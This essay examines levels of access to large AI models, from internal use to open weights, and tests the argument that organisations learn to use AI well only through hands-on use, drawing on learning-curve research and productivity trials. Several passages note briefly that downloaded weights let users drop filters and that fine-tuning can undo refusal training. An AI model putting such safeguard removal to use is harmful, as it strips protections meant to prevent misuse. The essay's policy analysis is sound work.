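# Open access to large AI models and the argument that expertise comes from hands-on use

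## Degrees of access to an AI model

The developer of an advanced AI model can keep it for its own staff, sell access to it over the internet, or publish it for anyone to download, and governments can encourage or forbid each option. Supporters of wide access argue that it helps research and competition and reduces dependence on a few large firms. Opponents warn of misuse, especially in cyberattacks and biology. One argument for wide access is that companies, hospitals, schools and public offices can learn what AI is good for only by working with it, so a society that wants competent institutions has to give them access to the models. Whether this argument holds depends partly on what access lets a user do, which differs greatly from one arrangement to another.

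### Weights, fine-tuning and safeguards

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one fragment (a "token") at a time. Its behaviour comes mostly from numbers called weights or parameters, which the program uses to calculate its output from its input. The weights start out random. The developer's computers then run the model over an enormous body of text, compare its prediction for each next token with the token that actually follows, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, the weights hold what the model has learned. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026, has 753 billion weights, according to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026).

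Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as a bank's past correspondence, so that its behaviour shifts towards them. Developers also do a great deal of further training before release, called post-training, which can change a model a lot. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and attributes every gain to post-training; the score on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, rose from 24.4 to 54.4. A customer's fine-tuning is usually far more modest. One method, low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra numbers to add to them. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025), a paper on what access to AI systems involves, describes such methods as less costly than full fine-tuning, though they sometimes perform worse.

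Anyone who has a model's weights can run it with freely available software and enough computing power. They don't need an account, the developer's approval or a connection to the developer's machines. They can also copy the weights, pass them on, keep them for decades, and fine-tune the model for purposes the developer dislikes.

The degree of access matters most for safeguards, the measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Developers train models to refuse some requests, screen questions and answers with filters, and watch accounts for signs of abuse. Filters and monitoring work only where someone runs them, so a user who downloads the weights can leave them out. Refusal training is built into the weights, but further training can undo it. Solaiman and colleagues note that fine-tuning can override guardrails even in a hosted model whose weights stay secret, including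 when the user means no harm.

A competitor can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, without obtaining its weights. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, typically so that a small model imitates a large one. It requires only the larger model's answers, which paying customers of a hosted model also receive. Developers also distill their own models. The Chinese company DeepSeek published distilled versions of its reasoning model R1, and Solaiman and colleagues report that one with 8 billion weights can run on a personal computer.

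### From internal use to full release

*Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) divides an access decision into three choices: which parts of a model to share (outputs, weights, code, training data), what people may do with them (sample, inspect, fine-tune, modify), and which groups may do it. Most current practice fits one of five combinations of these choices.

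The most closed level of access is internal use only, where the developer's staff can do anything with the model and outsiders can't use it at all. Outsiders learn about its abilities only from the developer or an invited tester.

Vetted access opens a model to people or organisations whom the developer or a government has approved. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, offers Claude Mythos 5.2 to vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Like other customers, these users send requests to a hosted model and do not receive its weights, but their version has fewer safeguards. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, approved security teams must generally let the company retain their data so that it can look for misuse. They may use the model only for their own organisation's security work unless they get further approval. Anthropic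 can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies.

General hosted access does not require vetting. Claude Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards added. These safeguards allow Anthropic to offer it to all users, according to the company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Customers reach it through a chat page or an API, a programming interface that lets their own software send requests. They can sample as many outputs as they pay for, but they cannot inspect the weights and can alter the model only through whatever fine-tuning the host offers.

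The developer can intervene in every exchange. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* sets a default of 30 days' data retention for safety monitoring, and many queries on cybersecurity or biology go automatically to a less capable model when the safeguards flag them. It is hard for outsiders to judge how much this rerouting affects ordinary work. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where the safeguards intervened. The loss is small on this one benchmark, but a team that works daily on malware or pathogens would encounter the safeguards far more often.

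Hosted access can also stop altogether. Anthropic's product pages still list its notices that Fable 5 and Mythos 5, earlier versions of the two models, had become unavailable, and later that it had restored them. Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, attributes the interruption to government directives. Providers may make smaller changes without notice. Solaiman and colleagues point out that a provider can replace the version of a model behind an API while customers are still building on it.

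With open weights, the developer gives up these powers. Z.ai published the GLM-5.3 weights on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and the repository record shows that downloading them requires no approval. A user can run the model privately, examine its internal calculations, fine-tune it and redistribute the result. Other people have already posted three fine-tuned versions and 37 compressed ones. Z.ai can stop issuing updates, delete its own copy or sue over a breach of the licence, but it cannot see what a private user does with the model. Kembery and colleagues stress that a developer cannot retract weights once people have downloaded and shared them.

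The developer's last chance to act therefore comes before it uploads the weights. *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026) reported that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, because the model had become so capable at finding and exploiting security flaws. Cornelißen (2026) remarks in *GLM-5.3* that outsiders cannot judge what the delay achieved.

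People often call such models "open source", which is usually inaccurate. In software, the term means that anyone may read, change and reuse the source code for any purpose. GLM-5.3's licence narrowly fails that test. It follows the permissive MIT licence almost word for word, but it requires companies that sell access to hosted models, and whose group revenue exceeds $10 billion over twelve months, to pass a security review by Z.ai before any commercial use. In *GLM-5.3*, the Italian IT firm noze judges that this clause puts the licence outside the definition of open-source software maintained by the Open Source Initiative, but that the licence works like MIT for nearly every other company.

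Whatever the licence, weights resemble a finished program more than its source code, since they let a user run the model without showing how it was made. In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative issued a definition of open-source AI that also requires the code and detailed information about the training data. "Open-weight" is the more exact term for a release of weights alone.

A fully open release supplies more than the weights. Ai2's *Olmo 3*, published in November 2025, presents a model with what Ai2, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, calls the entire model flow. Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, by a member of the team, lists the contents: the training data, the code, intermediate checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), the training logs and a technical report. These let outsiders study where a behaviour came from. In September 2026 Ai2 described how the company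 Goodfire had traced unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and tested fixes. Users of GLM-5.3 could not do the same with their model, because they have no training examples to search. Ai2 has continued this approach with five much smaller models, the largest with 2.7 billion weights, which it presented in *Introducing Olmicro* on 30 November 2026.

Arranging these degrees of access on one scale is convenient but a little misleading. Kembery and colleagues warn that the word "spectrum" suggests that usefulness increases with openness for every part of a model and every task. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are a counterexample. Mythos is closer to the closed end because fewer people may use it, but each of them gets more out of the model than a Fable customer does.

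### Release practice from 2019 to 2022

These arrangements took shape over about three years. In February 2019 the American company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion weights, but published only a much smaller version, citing the danger of mass-produced deceptive text. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. This was the best-known early case of staged release, in which a developer widens access in steps and checks for harm between them. In June 2020 OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-3, a model with 175 billion of them, private and let selected applicants use it through an API. It argued that it could cut off abusers and that few others could afford to run so large a model. Researchers who wanted a model of that size in public hands responded with BLOOM. BigScience, a collaboration of more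 than a thousand researchers coordinated by Hugging Face, trained it on a French public supercomputer and published the weights in July 2022. The group called BLOOM "open-access". Its licence let anyone download the model but prohibited a list of harmful uses, a restriction that open-source licences do not allow.

### Permission, means and the freedom to alter

A person may be allowed to use an AI model without having the means to use it, and may have both without being free to alter it. Debates about openness often conflate the three. *Beyond Release*, by Solaiman and colleagues, focuses on this problem. It uses "release" to mean only whether a component, such as the weights or the training data, is available. Whether people can use that component depends on resourcing (the computing power and money to host and run it), technical usability (interfaces, skills, licences, and restrictions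 by age or region) and utility (whether the system meets its users' particular needs).

Resourcing a model includes providing enough memory to hold it, which is roughly the number of weights multiplied by the bytes per weight. At two bytes each, GLM-5.3's 753 billion weights fill about 1,500 gigabytes (Cornelißen gives 1,508). An H100, a common AI chip, holds 80 gigabytes and cost about $25,000 when Solaiman and colleagues wrote in early 2025. At that price, the nineteen chips needed just to load the model would cost about $475,000, before servers, electricity and staff.

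Quantisation reduces the memory a model needs by storing each weight with fewer digits, with some loss of quality. A moderately compressed version of GLM-5.3 needs 467 gigabytes, which Cornelißen calculates would just fit on a desktop computer costing a little over €10,000. The most compressed version needs 217 gigabytes, but its quality is markedly lower. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash, released under a plain MIT licence, had 441,348 downloads by 2 September, compared with 94,403 for the full model, by noze's count. Downloads are a poor measure of users, since one organisation may download a model many times, but such a wide gap is consistent with the view that hardware keeps many people from using the larger model.

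Altering a model can take more memory than loading it. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that full fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, needs 3.25 terabytes of memory, about four times what loading the model at its original precision takes. An organisation without such machines can rent them or pay another company to host the model. If it pays a host, it depends partly on that company, as it would with hosted access, but it can move to a different host and still use the same model.

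A model's usability and utility can also matter more than its terms of release. People can use a chat page without technical training, whereas someone has to install and configure downloaded weights. Language support matters too. In the comparison by Solaiman and colleagues, Llama 3.1 supported eight languages and DeepSeek v3 supported more than fifty, including Vietnamese. For a school in Hanoi, that difference would probably matter more than any term in either licence.

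| Model | Who may use it | What running it takes | What a user can alter | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Approved security professionals and life scientists | $8 per million tokens of input, $40 per million of output | Instructions and surrounding software | Monitor, restrict, withdraw |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Paying customers | The same prices | Instructions and surrounding software | Monitor, reroute queries, withdraw |
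| GLM-5.3 | Anyone, with a review for the largest hosting firms | 217 to 1,508 gigabytes of memory | The weights | Enforce the licence |
| Olmo 3 (32 billion weights) | Anyone | About 64 gigabytes at two bytes per weight | The weights, the training data and the training code | Publish newer versions |

Anthropic charges the same for Mythos 5.2 as for Fable 5.2, but Mythos requires approval, so a security team without approval can't get access by paying more. A university department has permission to run GLM-5.3 at full precision but may be half a million dollars short of what it would need. Olmo 3 fits on a single H100, and its users may change anything about it. But it has less than a twentieth as many weights as GLM-5.3, so users would still need a larger model for the hardest work.

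## The argument that expertise comes from use

The argument from hands-on use starts from the claim that only the people who do a job can find out which parts of it a large language model can do, and only by trying. A hospital that buys an X-ray machine also gets a manual, a training course and a list of the examinations the maker designed it for. When the hospital subscribes to a language model, it gets a text box from a developer that has tested the model on general tasks but has not worked out which parts of the hospital's work the model can do.

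### Who makes the argument

Ethan Mollick, who teaches innovation and entrepreneurship at the Wharton School, has made the argument most directly. He told Stanford Seed (2024), a Stanford business school institute that works with entrepreneurs in emerging markets, that AI has no secret instruction manual, although many people think it does. OpenAI, he said, has never considered how its models might help a small business owner in Sierra Leone. The owner can find out only through "disciplined experimentation", by which Mollick means using a model for as much of one's work as possible.

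Mollick turned this into advice for companies in *Making AI Work* (2025), an essay in his newsletter, One Useful Thing. Workers report large gains from AI (in one American survey they said that it cut a 90-minute task to 30 minutes), while companies mostly report small to moderate ones. Mollick explains this gap by arguing that a company benefits only once it reorganises work around the tool, and that nobody can sell it a plan for doing so. Consultants and software vendors offer approaches that suit many companies at once, and AI developers release models without knowing their best uses, so the company has to rely on its own people. Employees, whom he calls the Crowd, try AI on their own tasks. A small team, the Lab, tests what they find and spreads it, while Leadership decides what the company wants from AI and makes it safe for employees to admit that they use it. Experienced workers matter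 most in this scheme because they can easily tell whether AI is useful for a task, which outsiders and even juniors who know AI well cannot.

OpenAI has made a similar argument about whole societies. *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), its statement about artificial general intelligence (AI that is generally smarter than humans), favored a gradual transition over a sudden one. The company argued that if developers release successively stronger systems, people and institutions can "personally experience" the benefits and downsides while the stakes are still fairly low. It added that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, which made it very difficult to plan without experience.

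This reasoning assumes that progress is fairly smooth, as OpenAI explains in a later statement, *How we think about safety and alignment*. If each system is only somewhat stronger than the last, using the current one is the best preparation for the next. If AI instead went from toy problems to changing the world in one leap, people would learn little from today's models about the one that mattered. OpenAI takes the first view and calls its policy iterative deployment. The company says it also learns from this policy, because real use reveals kinds of misuse and failure that its own tests miss.

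The US government adopted a version of the argument in July 2025. In its AI Action Plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the Trump administration wrote that the bottleneck was slow adoption, particularly in large, established organisations, and not necessarily the availability of models. It named healthcare as especially slow and blamed distrust, poor understanding of the technology, complex regulation and a lack of clear standards. It proposed a "try-first" culture, supported by regulatory sandboxes where companies and researchers could test AI tools quickly if they agreed to share their data and results. *Reacting to the AI Action Plan*, a commentary from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, describes such experiments as essential to institutional learning, including at regulators like the Food and Drug Administration.

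The passage is weaker support for releasing more models than its "try-first" slogan suggests. If hospitals can already get models but don't use them, releasing another will change little for them. The administration encouraged open-weight models in the same document, but for other reasons.

### The six premises

None of these sources sets out the argument step by step. A complete version needs six premises:

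1. Nobody knows in advance what a model does well in a given organisation's work.
2. Manuals, vendors and reports cannot supply that knowledge; people who know the work must find it.
3. Use gives people feedback good enough to learn from.
4. What individuals learn becomes something the organisation keeps.
5. The expertise is worth more than the mistakes people make on the way, including mistakes that harm others.
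6. No narrower access would yield the same expertise.

Conclusion: advanced models should be widely available.

The first two premises, about where knowledge of AI can come from, give the argument most of its intuitive appeal. The next three are easier to doubt. Suppose a lawyer files a brief citing a court case that a chatbot invented. The lawyer learns from this only if someone notices (premise 3), the firm learns only if the lawyer tells colleagues (premise 4), and the mistake may harm the client (premise 5). Premise 6 links the value of experience to a policy on access. Without it, a government could accept the other premises and still prefer narrower access.

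OpenAI holds the last two premises only conditionally. In 2023 it wrote that it would significantly change its plans if the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment shifted. In its later statement, OpenAI says it may limit some models to trusted users, or release tools built with a model but not the model itself. It treats publishing weights as a separate decision that should take into account how a malicious user could modify the model.

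### Why practice teaches what manuals leave out

The idea that people learn by producing things is much older than AI. In the 1950s economists found that growth in machinery explained only part of the growth in income. They attributed the rest to technical progress, which their models treated as a function of time. In *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing*, first published in 1962, the American economist Kenneth Arrow (1971) objected that projecting a trend is a confession of ignorance and gives policymakers nothing to change. He proposed experience as the cause of technical progress.

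Part of his evidence came from aircraft factories. As Geanakoplos, in *Arrow's "Learning by Doing" and Complexity Economics*, recounts, the engineer T. P. Wright had found in 1936 that the labour needed to build the Nth airframe followed a simple formula:

hours for the Nth airframe = b × N^(−1/3)

Here b is the number of hours needed to build the first airframe. Each doubling of N cuts the hours by about a fifth. The eighth airframe takes half as long as the first, the sixty-fourth a quarter as long, and the 512th an eighth as long. Experience therefore keeps helping, but each halving of the time requires eight times as many airframes. Arrow concluded from psychological research that people learn by solving new problems and gain little from repeating old ones. He therefore tied learning to investment in new machines, because they keep changing the problem.

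AI users keep facing new problems because developers replace their models every few months. On Arrow's account, this should keep users learning, as long as they try new tasks and don't just reuse last year's prompts. But the aircraft makers could see their improvement more easily, because they could count the hours per airframe and watch the number fall. A hospital ward that drafts letters with a chatbot has no comparable figure unless somebody records one.

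Arrow's theory does not explain why experienced people can't write down what they have learned. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi explained this by what he called tacit knowing, in which we know things that we cannot tell. We know some things only by relying on them while we attend to something else, and they lose their meaning when we focus on them. Von Hippel (1994), in *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving*, gives the example of swimmers, who stay afloat partly because they never empty their lungs completely, though most don't know they do this. Medical experts likewise reach diagnoses by following rules they are generally unaware of. Polanyi thought that a skill of this kind could pass only by example, from master to apprentice.

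That supports premise 2 less than it may seem to. An apprentice needs a master who has practised, and both need something to practise on. But the master can come from elsewhere, so under Polanyi's theory a hospital could hire a doctor who learned to use AI at another hospital.

Eric von Hippel, who studies innovation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asks how much it costs to move knowledge rather than whether it can be moved. He defines the stickiness of information as the extra expenditure needed to transfer it to a particular place in a form that a particular person can use. This cost can be considerable even between willing partners. In 26 international technology transfers that he cites, it averaged 19% of the total project cost and ranged from 2% to 59%. When information is sticky, he argues, people tend to solve problems where the information already is. Airlines, for instance,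 learned so much from operating one type of jet engine that after a decade, maintaining it cost only 30% of what it had at first.

His study with Marcie Tyre of machines that assembled circuit boards comes closest to the situation of an organisation with a new AI model. The two researchers examined 27 failures that occurred after the machines went into use. No single fact the designers needed was hard to send from the factory to their laboratory, but nobody could tell which facts mattered without trial and error in the factory. Sending everything in advance would have meant describing almost the whole factory. The engineers instead travelled back and forth, changing sites about twice per problem on average. An AI developer faces the same difficulty with a hospital's abbreviations, referral habits and half-finished records.

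### How much can come from outside

The first premise is sound in a modest form, because results from elsewhere often don't show what a model will do in a particular organisation. In the Stanford interview, Mollick described a controlled experiment in which entrepreneurs in Kenya received advice from GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. By his account, the strongest entrepreneurs became 18% more profitable and the weakest did worse. A shopkeeper who knew only the average effect could not have told whether to expect a gain or a loss. But "nobody knows" is an exaggeration if taken literally, since one can safely predict that a current model will turn clear notes into a readable letter.

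The second premise, that outside sources "cannot" supply the knowledge, is harder to defend, and some of the evidence against it comes from Mollick. Stanford Seed describes his book, *Co-Intelligence*, as a practical guide to working with AI. Darius Teter, who interviewed him, said he had found Mollick's prompts and shared them around the building. In Mollick's own scheme for companies, the Lab's first job is to collect prompts from the employees who devised them and distribute them widely. If departments can share prompts, hospitals presumably can too. The US government evidently also expects results to be useful beyond the place that produced them, since it wants participants in its sandboxes to share them openly and plans to measure, sector by sector, how much AI raises productivity at realistic tasks.

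Von Hippel borrows a distinction from the economist Richard Nelson between generic knowledge of how a technology works and knowledge of specific designs and practices. Generic knowledge passes easily between professionals because they have a common way of describing it, while specific knowledge is often hard to acquire and to pass on. For example, a leaflet can warn that a model may invent references, which is generic knowledge. But if a model confuses two abbreviations that one cardiology department uses for different drugs, somebody has to catch it making the mistake.

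Good leaflets don't make practice redundant either. Von Hippel cites research showing that firms use outside knowledge better when they already have related knowledge, and that countries that did no research themselves borrowed little agricultural science. A training course on AI will probably help people more if they have already seen a model fail at something they understand.

An organisation can also obtain a working tool without becoming expert. In one of von Hippel's cases, a Danish bakery developed a frozen cake for a British retail chain. Over three months the chain baked, smelled and tasted five versions, and the bakery adjusted the recipe each time. The bakery needed the chain's local knowledge, but the chain did not have to learn how to develop a cake. A software firm could similarly fit an AI system to a hospital, with doctors commenting on drafts. Premise 2 needs rewording to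 allow for this. People who know the work have to take part in the search, but they don't have to do it alone. If the hospital wants only good letters, it may not need much expertise of its own, though it does need some to choose between suppliers or notice when the letters get worse.

The skill may also lose its value. Mollick wrote in 2025 that prompting techniques were becoming less important as models got better at working out what a user wants. In 2024 he had already estimated, as a loose rule of thumb, that it takes about ten hours to get a sense of what these systems can do. If that is about right, a few weeks of access would be enough to start with, and better models may shorten the time further. But even if models become easier to prompt, users still need to know which tasks to hand over and how to tell when the results are bad.

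### Three kinds of expertise

"Expertise in AI" covers at least three abilities, which need different amounts of access. Operating skill is the ability to get good results from a model. Judgement of fit is knowing which tasks a model should be given. Evaluation is the ability to measure how a model performs and fails, including under attack. A person can have one of these abilities without the others. A doctor may be excellent at getting a chatbot to write clear letters, but trust it unwisely with dose calculations and not know how often it makes mistakes in either task.

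Operating skill requires the least access. A chat page is enough, and much of what people learn on one model (giving it context, asking for a second version, checking the figures) carries over to others. Someone could learn most of this skill on a model well behind the frontier.

To judge whether a model suits their work, people need to know that work well and try the model on it, using real documents. Permission to enter confidential material can therefore matter more than the choice of model. This kind of expertise also goes out of date. A security team that had judged GLM-5.2 too weak at finding software flaws would have had to test again when GLM-5.3 appeared. Mollick advises companies to build systems that today's models cannot yet run properly and to plug in each new model when it appears. On this view, an organisation needs continuing access to current models, because opinions formed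 in a single trial period would soon be outdated.

People learn to evaluate AI models by starting with cases whose right answers they already know. Mollick tested Manus, an AI agent, by giving it the description and financial projections of a fictional start-up. These came from a business simulation that he and his colleagues had built and never put online, and on which teams of students had spent dozens of hours. Because he knew the material, he could judge the resulting 45-page analysis. He found it far more thorough than he would expect from talented students, with far fewer mistakes, though he noted that the agent tended to extrapolate without asking him. He calls this method "vibe benchmarking", and here it relied on one person judging one case. A hospital would want several hundred cases, a written standard for errors and more than one person marking the results.

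Hosted access through an API allows that kind of test. It is less suited to testing under attack, because the provider's rules may forbid attempts to break the safeguards and its filters may interfere. A laboratory that asked Claude Fable 5.2 about dangerous pathogens might partly be testing a less capable model, because Anthropic reroutes such queries to one. Evaluators who want to examine a model's internal calculations, or see how it behaves after someone has trained the refusals away, generally need the weights or special permission from the developer. Few hospitals will ever do this work, but a national testing institute might do it for all of them.

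### Three hospitals

Three hypothetical hospitals want AI to draft discharge letters, which tell a patient's family doctor what happened in hospital and which medicines to continue. The first has access to a hosted model, the second has a model's weights and the third has neither.

Confidentiality makes hands-on use harder at the first hospital but doesn't prevent it. Mollick notes that companies can buy versions that comply with HIPAA, the American law on the privacy of health records, and that no major developer trains its models on data from business customers. Doctors can draft letters from real records and discover, say, that the model keeps listing medicines the patient stopped taking months ago. The quality team can run 500 old cases through the API and count the omissions. The hospital can develop all three kinds of expertise, though it can't do the more aggressive forms of testing.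 Its main weakness is that the provider may change the model, and last spring's count of omissions would then no longer apply to the system in use.

The second hospital can keep every record on its own machines and test a version of the model that stays the same until the hospital changes it. It has to pay for equipment and staff, though a smaller model costs less. Its doctors learn nothing from the model's weights until someone builds them an interface. They then learn about discharge letters exactly as the doctors at the first hospital do, by drafting and correcting them. The technical staff gain most of the additional expertise, because they learn how to host, fine-tune and probe a model.

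The third hospital's lawyers have banned AI. Mollick says that adoption often stalls in a company's legal department. Managers here can read other hospitals' results and send two doctors to the first hospital for a month, to learn as Polanyi's apprentices did. The doctors would return with real operating skill and some sense of what to watch for, but they wouldn't know how well the model handles their own hospital's records. The ban probably doesn't stop use, either. According to One Useful Thing, over 40% of American workers say that they use AI at work, while official company chatbots typically reach only about 20% of staff. These figures are not specific to hospitals, but some doctors at the third one are surely pasting notes into private accounts. They learn something from this but are afraid to tell their colleagues, and nobody checks the resulting letters.

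For this task, going from no access to hosted access makes a far larger difference than going from hosted access to access to the weights. This supports the value of hands-on use, but it counts against premise 6 if "narrower access" includes access without the weights.

### From use to published weights

Even if premises 1 to 5 are all true, they show only that organisations should be able to use good models on their own work, not that developers must publish weights. A hosted model divides the work between developer and user much as manufacturers and customers divided it in von Hippel's account of custom computer chips. Customers used to describe the chip they wanted, wait for a prototype, find faults and send it back. Manufacturers then packaged their knowledge of production into design software that let customers lay out a circuit and simulate it themselves. It paid the manufacturers to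 do this because every customer needed the same knowledge about production, while each customer's knowledge of its own product was useful only once. Customers learned to design chips through their own trial and error, while the manufacturer kept the factory.

The conclusion also covers everybody, although the premises concern institutions. A scheme that approved every hospital, school and public office but excluded anonymous users could satisfy the first five premises. How well such schemes work is a practical question that has become more pressing since 2024, when Mollick could tell entrepreneurs that the best models were available to everyone and that companies had no better ones in secret. Anthropic now reserves Mythos 5.2 for approved users, so other organisations can't try it to see what it would do for them.

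OpenAI's argument for gradual deployment does not close this gap, because it is mainly about pace. The company wrote in 2023 that it wanted to learn by deploying "less powerful versions of the technology". That is compatible with holding back the strongest model while institutions get used to the one before it. In Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, the blogger Scott Alexander objected that the argument, as written, does not support developing AI at full speed either. OpenAI has since attributed its caution over GPT-2 in 2019 to its old belief in a sudden breakthrough. Miles Brundage, the company's former head of policy research, disagrees. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* reports his view that the step-by-step release of GPT-2 was already iterative deployment. If he is right, one policy can include both learning from use and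 withholding a model for some months.

In AGORA's copy of the plan, the US government supported open weights on the grounds that start-ups should not have to depend on one supplier, that many businesses and public bodies hold data too sensitive to send to a supplier, and that researchers often need the weights for rigorous experiments. It did not rest its case on "try-first" learning. The first two reasons concern control and independence, and would still apply even if a hospital could learn everything it needed from a hosted model.

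## Whether people get better at AI by using it

The third premise of the argument from hands-on use is that working with a model gives people good enough feedback to learn from. Psychologists have studied this issue in other professions and found that years of experience make people expert in some kinds of work but mostly just confident in others.

### When practice produces skill

Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied the quick and mostly good decisions of fire commanders, expected to disagree about expert intuition. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the two psychologists agreed that it requires two conditions. The environment has to offer valid cues, meaning signs that reliably go with a particular outcome, and people need enough opportunity to learn those cues. Nurses in neonatal intensive care can meet both conditions, and some recognised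 life-threatening infections in infants before the blood tests came back positive. A stock trader probably can't, because the price of a stock already reflects any public information that would predict it.

Kahneman and Klein also list good feedback among the factors that separate professions with real experts from those without. But people can ignore feedback. Kahneman once assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, yet he kept feeling sure about each candidate. Experience can even teach the wrong lesson. An early 20th-century physician often had a hunch that a patient was about to develop typhoid, and checked by feeling the patient's tongue. He didn't wash his hands, so he infected his patients, and their illness seemed to confirm his hunches.

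Among the common uses of AI, programming comes closest to meeting the conditions. If a model writes code that crashes, the user finds out within seconds, often with an error message that points to the faulty line. A user who already knows the total can check a spreadsheet formula just as quickly. The feedback is incomplete, though, because code can run without errors and still be insecure or hard to maintain, and those faults may be discovered a year later by someone else.

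A summary of a court judgment gives its reader far less to learn from. The model writes fluent sentences whether or not the summary is accurate, so fluency is not a valid cue. The lawyer can discover a mistake only by reading the judgment, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. Discharge letters have the same weakness. A missing medicine may be discovered weeks later at the family doctor's, and the hospital may never hear about it. Doctors can get better feedback by checking their first fifty letters against the records, but they save little or no time on those letters.

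Kahneman and Klein cite a review by the psychologist James Shanteau, who found that expertise develops more easily when the thing people judge stays the same. AI models keep changing. Expertise also tends to be patchy. Auditors who are good with hard figures such as unpaid invoices may be much worse at spotting signs of fraud. A person who has become good at getting code from a model may have learned little about its legal summaries.

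### What longtime users do better

The best evidence for the premise comes from Anthropic, which has a stake in it. *Learning curves* (2026) sampled a million conversations held on the Claude website and through the API from 5 to 12 February 2026. Conversations by people who had signed up at least six months earlier succeeded about 5 percentage points more often than everyone else's.

Those users might have been asking for easier things, so the researchers compared people within narrow categories of task, such as valuing a particular company. The gap shrank to about 3 percentage points. It was about 4 when they also controlled for the model, the type of use and the country. The report's summary gives a 10% higher success rate, a relative figure that makes the gap sound larger than it is.

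Longer-standing users also went back and forth with Claude more than newer users did, and were less likely to hand over a whole task with a single instruction. They were 7 percentage points more likely to use it for work. Anthropic had earlier guessed that sophisticated users would automate more, but these results suggest the opposite.

None of this shows that the users improved. People who joined early may have been better at using AI from the first day, perhaps because many were programmers, and controls for task and country do not capture aptitude. The data also leave out people who signed up a year ago, got poor results and left. Even if nobody had learned anything, the older group would still look better than the newer one, because its least successful members had already gone. Anthropic acknowledges both problems and expects to separate them from learning as it collects more data.

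The measure of success is another weakness. Claude judged whether each conversation had succeeded from the transcript alone, which couldn't show whether the company valuation proved accurate or the letter left out a medicine. A conversation in which the user happily accepts a wrong answer looks much like a successful one. The comparison also measures experience in months since sign-up, so a person who opened an account a year ago and used it twice that week counts as a longtime user. A much better test would follow the same people from their first week and independently check a sample of their work.

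### Developers who misjudged their own speed

If any group gets better at AI by using it, programmers should. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems. The 16 participants were developers who had worked on their large open-source projects for five years on average. They listed real tasks from those projects and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For nearly all tasks, a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 246 tasks.

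Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. Experts in economics and machine learning, whom METR offered money for accurate forecasts, were even further off, having predicted savings of 39% and 38% respectively.

The developers could generally tell a long task from a short one, because they had years of feedback about that. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it, where 1 would be perfect. But a developer does each task only once, either with AI or without it, and never sees how long it would have taken the other way. People would need that comparison to learn whether AI saves them time, and ordinary use doesn't provide it.

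Becker and colleagues also found no clear improvement over developers' first 50 hours with Cursor. The one developer with more than 50 hours' experience took about 25% less time with AI, which suggested that the benefit might come late. A second developer later said they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours before the trial. Including that developer's tasks moved the estimated effect to roughly zero, and one or two people are too few to settle whether longer experience helps.

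The slowdown is now out of date. METR began a new trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that AI cut the time spent on tasks by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. The margins of error ran from 38% faster to 9% slower for the first group and from 15% faster to 9% slower for the second, so both results are consistent with no effect. METR considers the figures unreliable and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, and models have improved a great deal since then.

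Better models do not by themselves correct people's beliefs about how much they gain. In spring 2026 METR surveyed 349 technical workers, who reported a median threefold increase in speed and an increase of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work. More experienced AI users reported larger gains in value, which could be a sign of growing skill. But METR's survey report (2026) gives reasons to doubt the self-reported gains. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group. METR leans weakly towards the explanation that they knew about the earlier trial and corrected for it, though they may also do different work. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least tenfold gains on two or more measures. It could inspect published work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the change.

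### Confidence and AI literacy

People misjudge AI-assisted work outside programming too. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (2024), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues gave 246 people 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test and required them to consult ChatGPT on each one. On average, participants got 13.0 right but thought they had got 16.5. An earlier sample of people without AI had averaged 9.5. The comparison suggests that ChatGPT helped, but the researchers did not assign people to the two groups at random. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.7, slightly more than people working with it.

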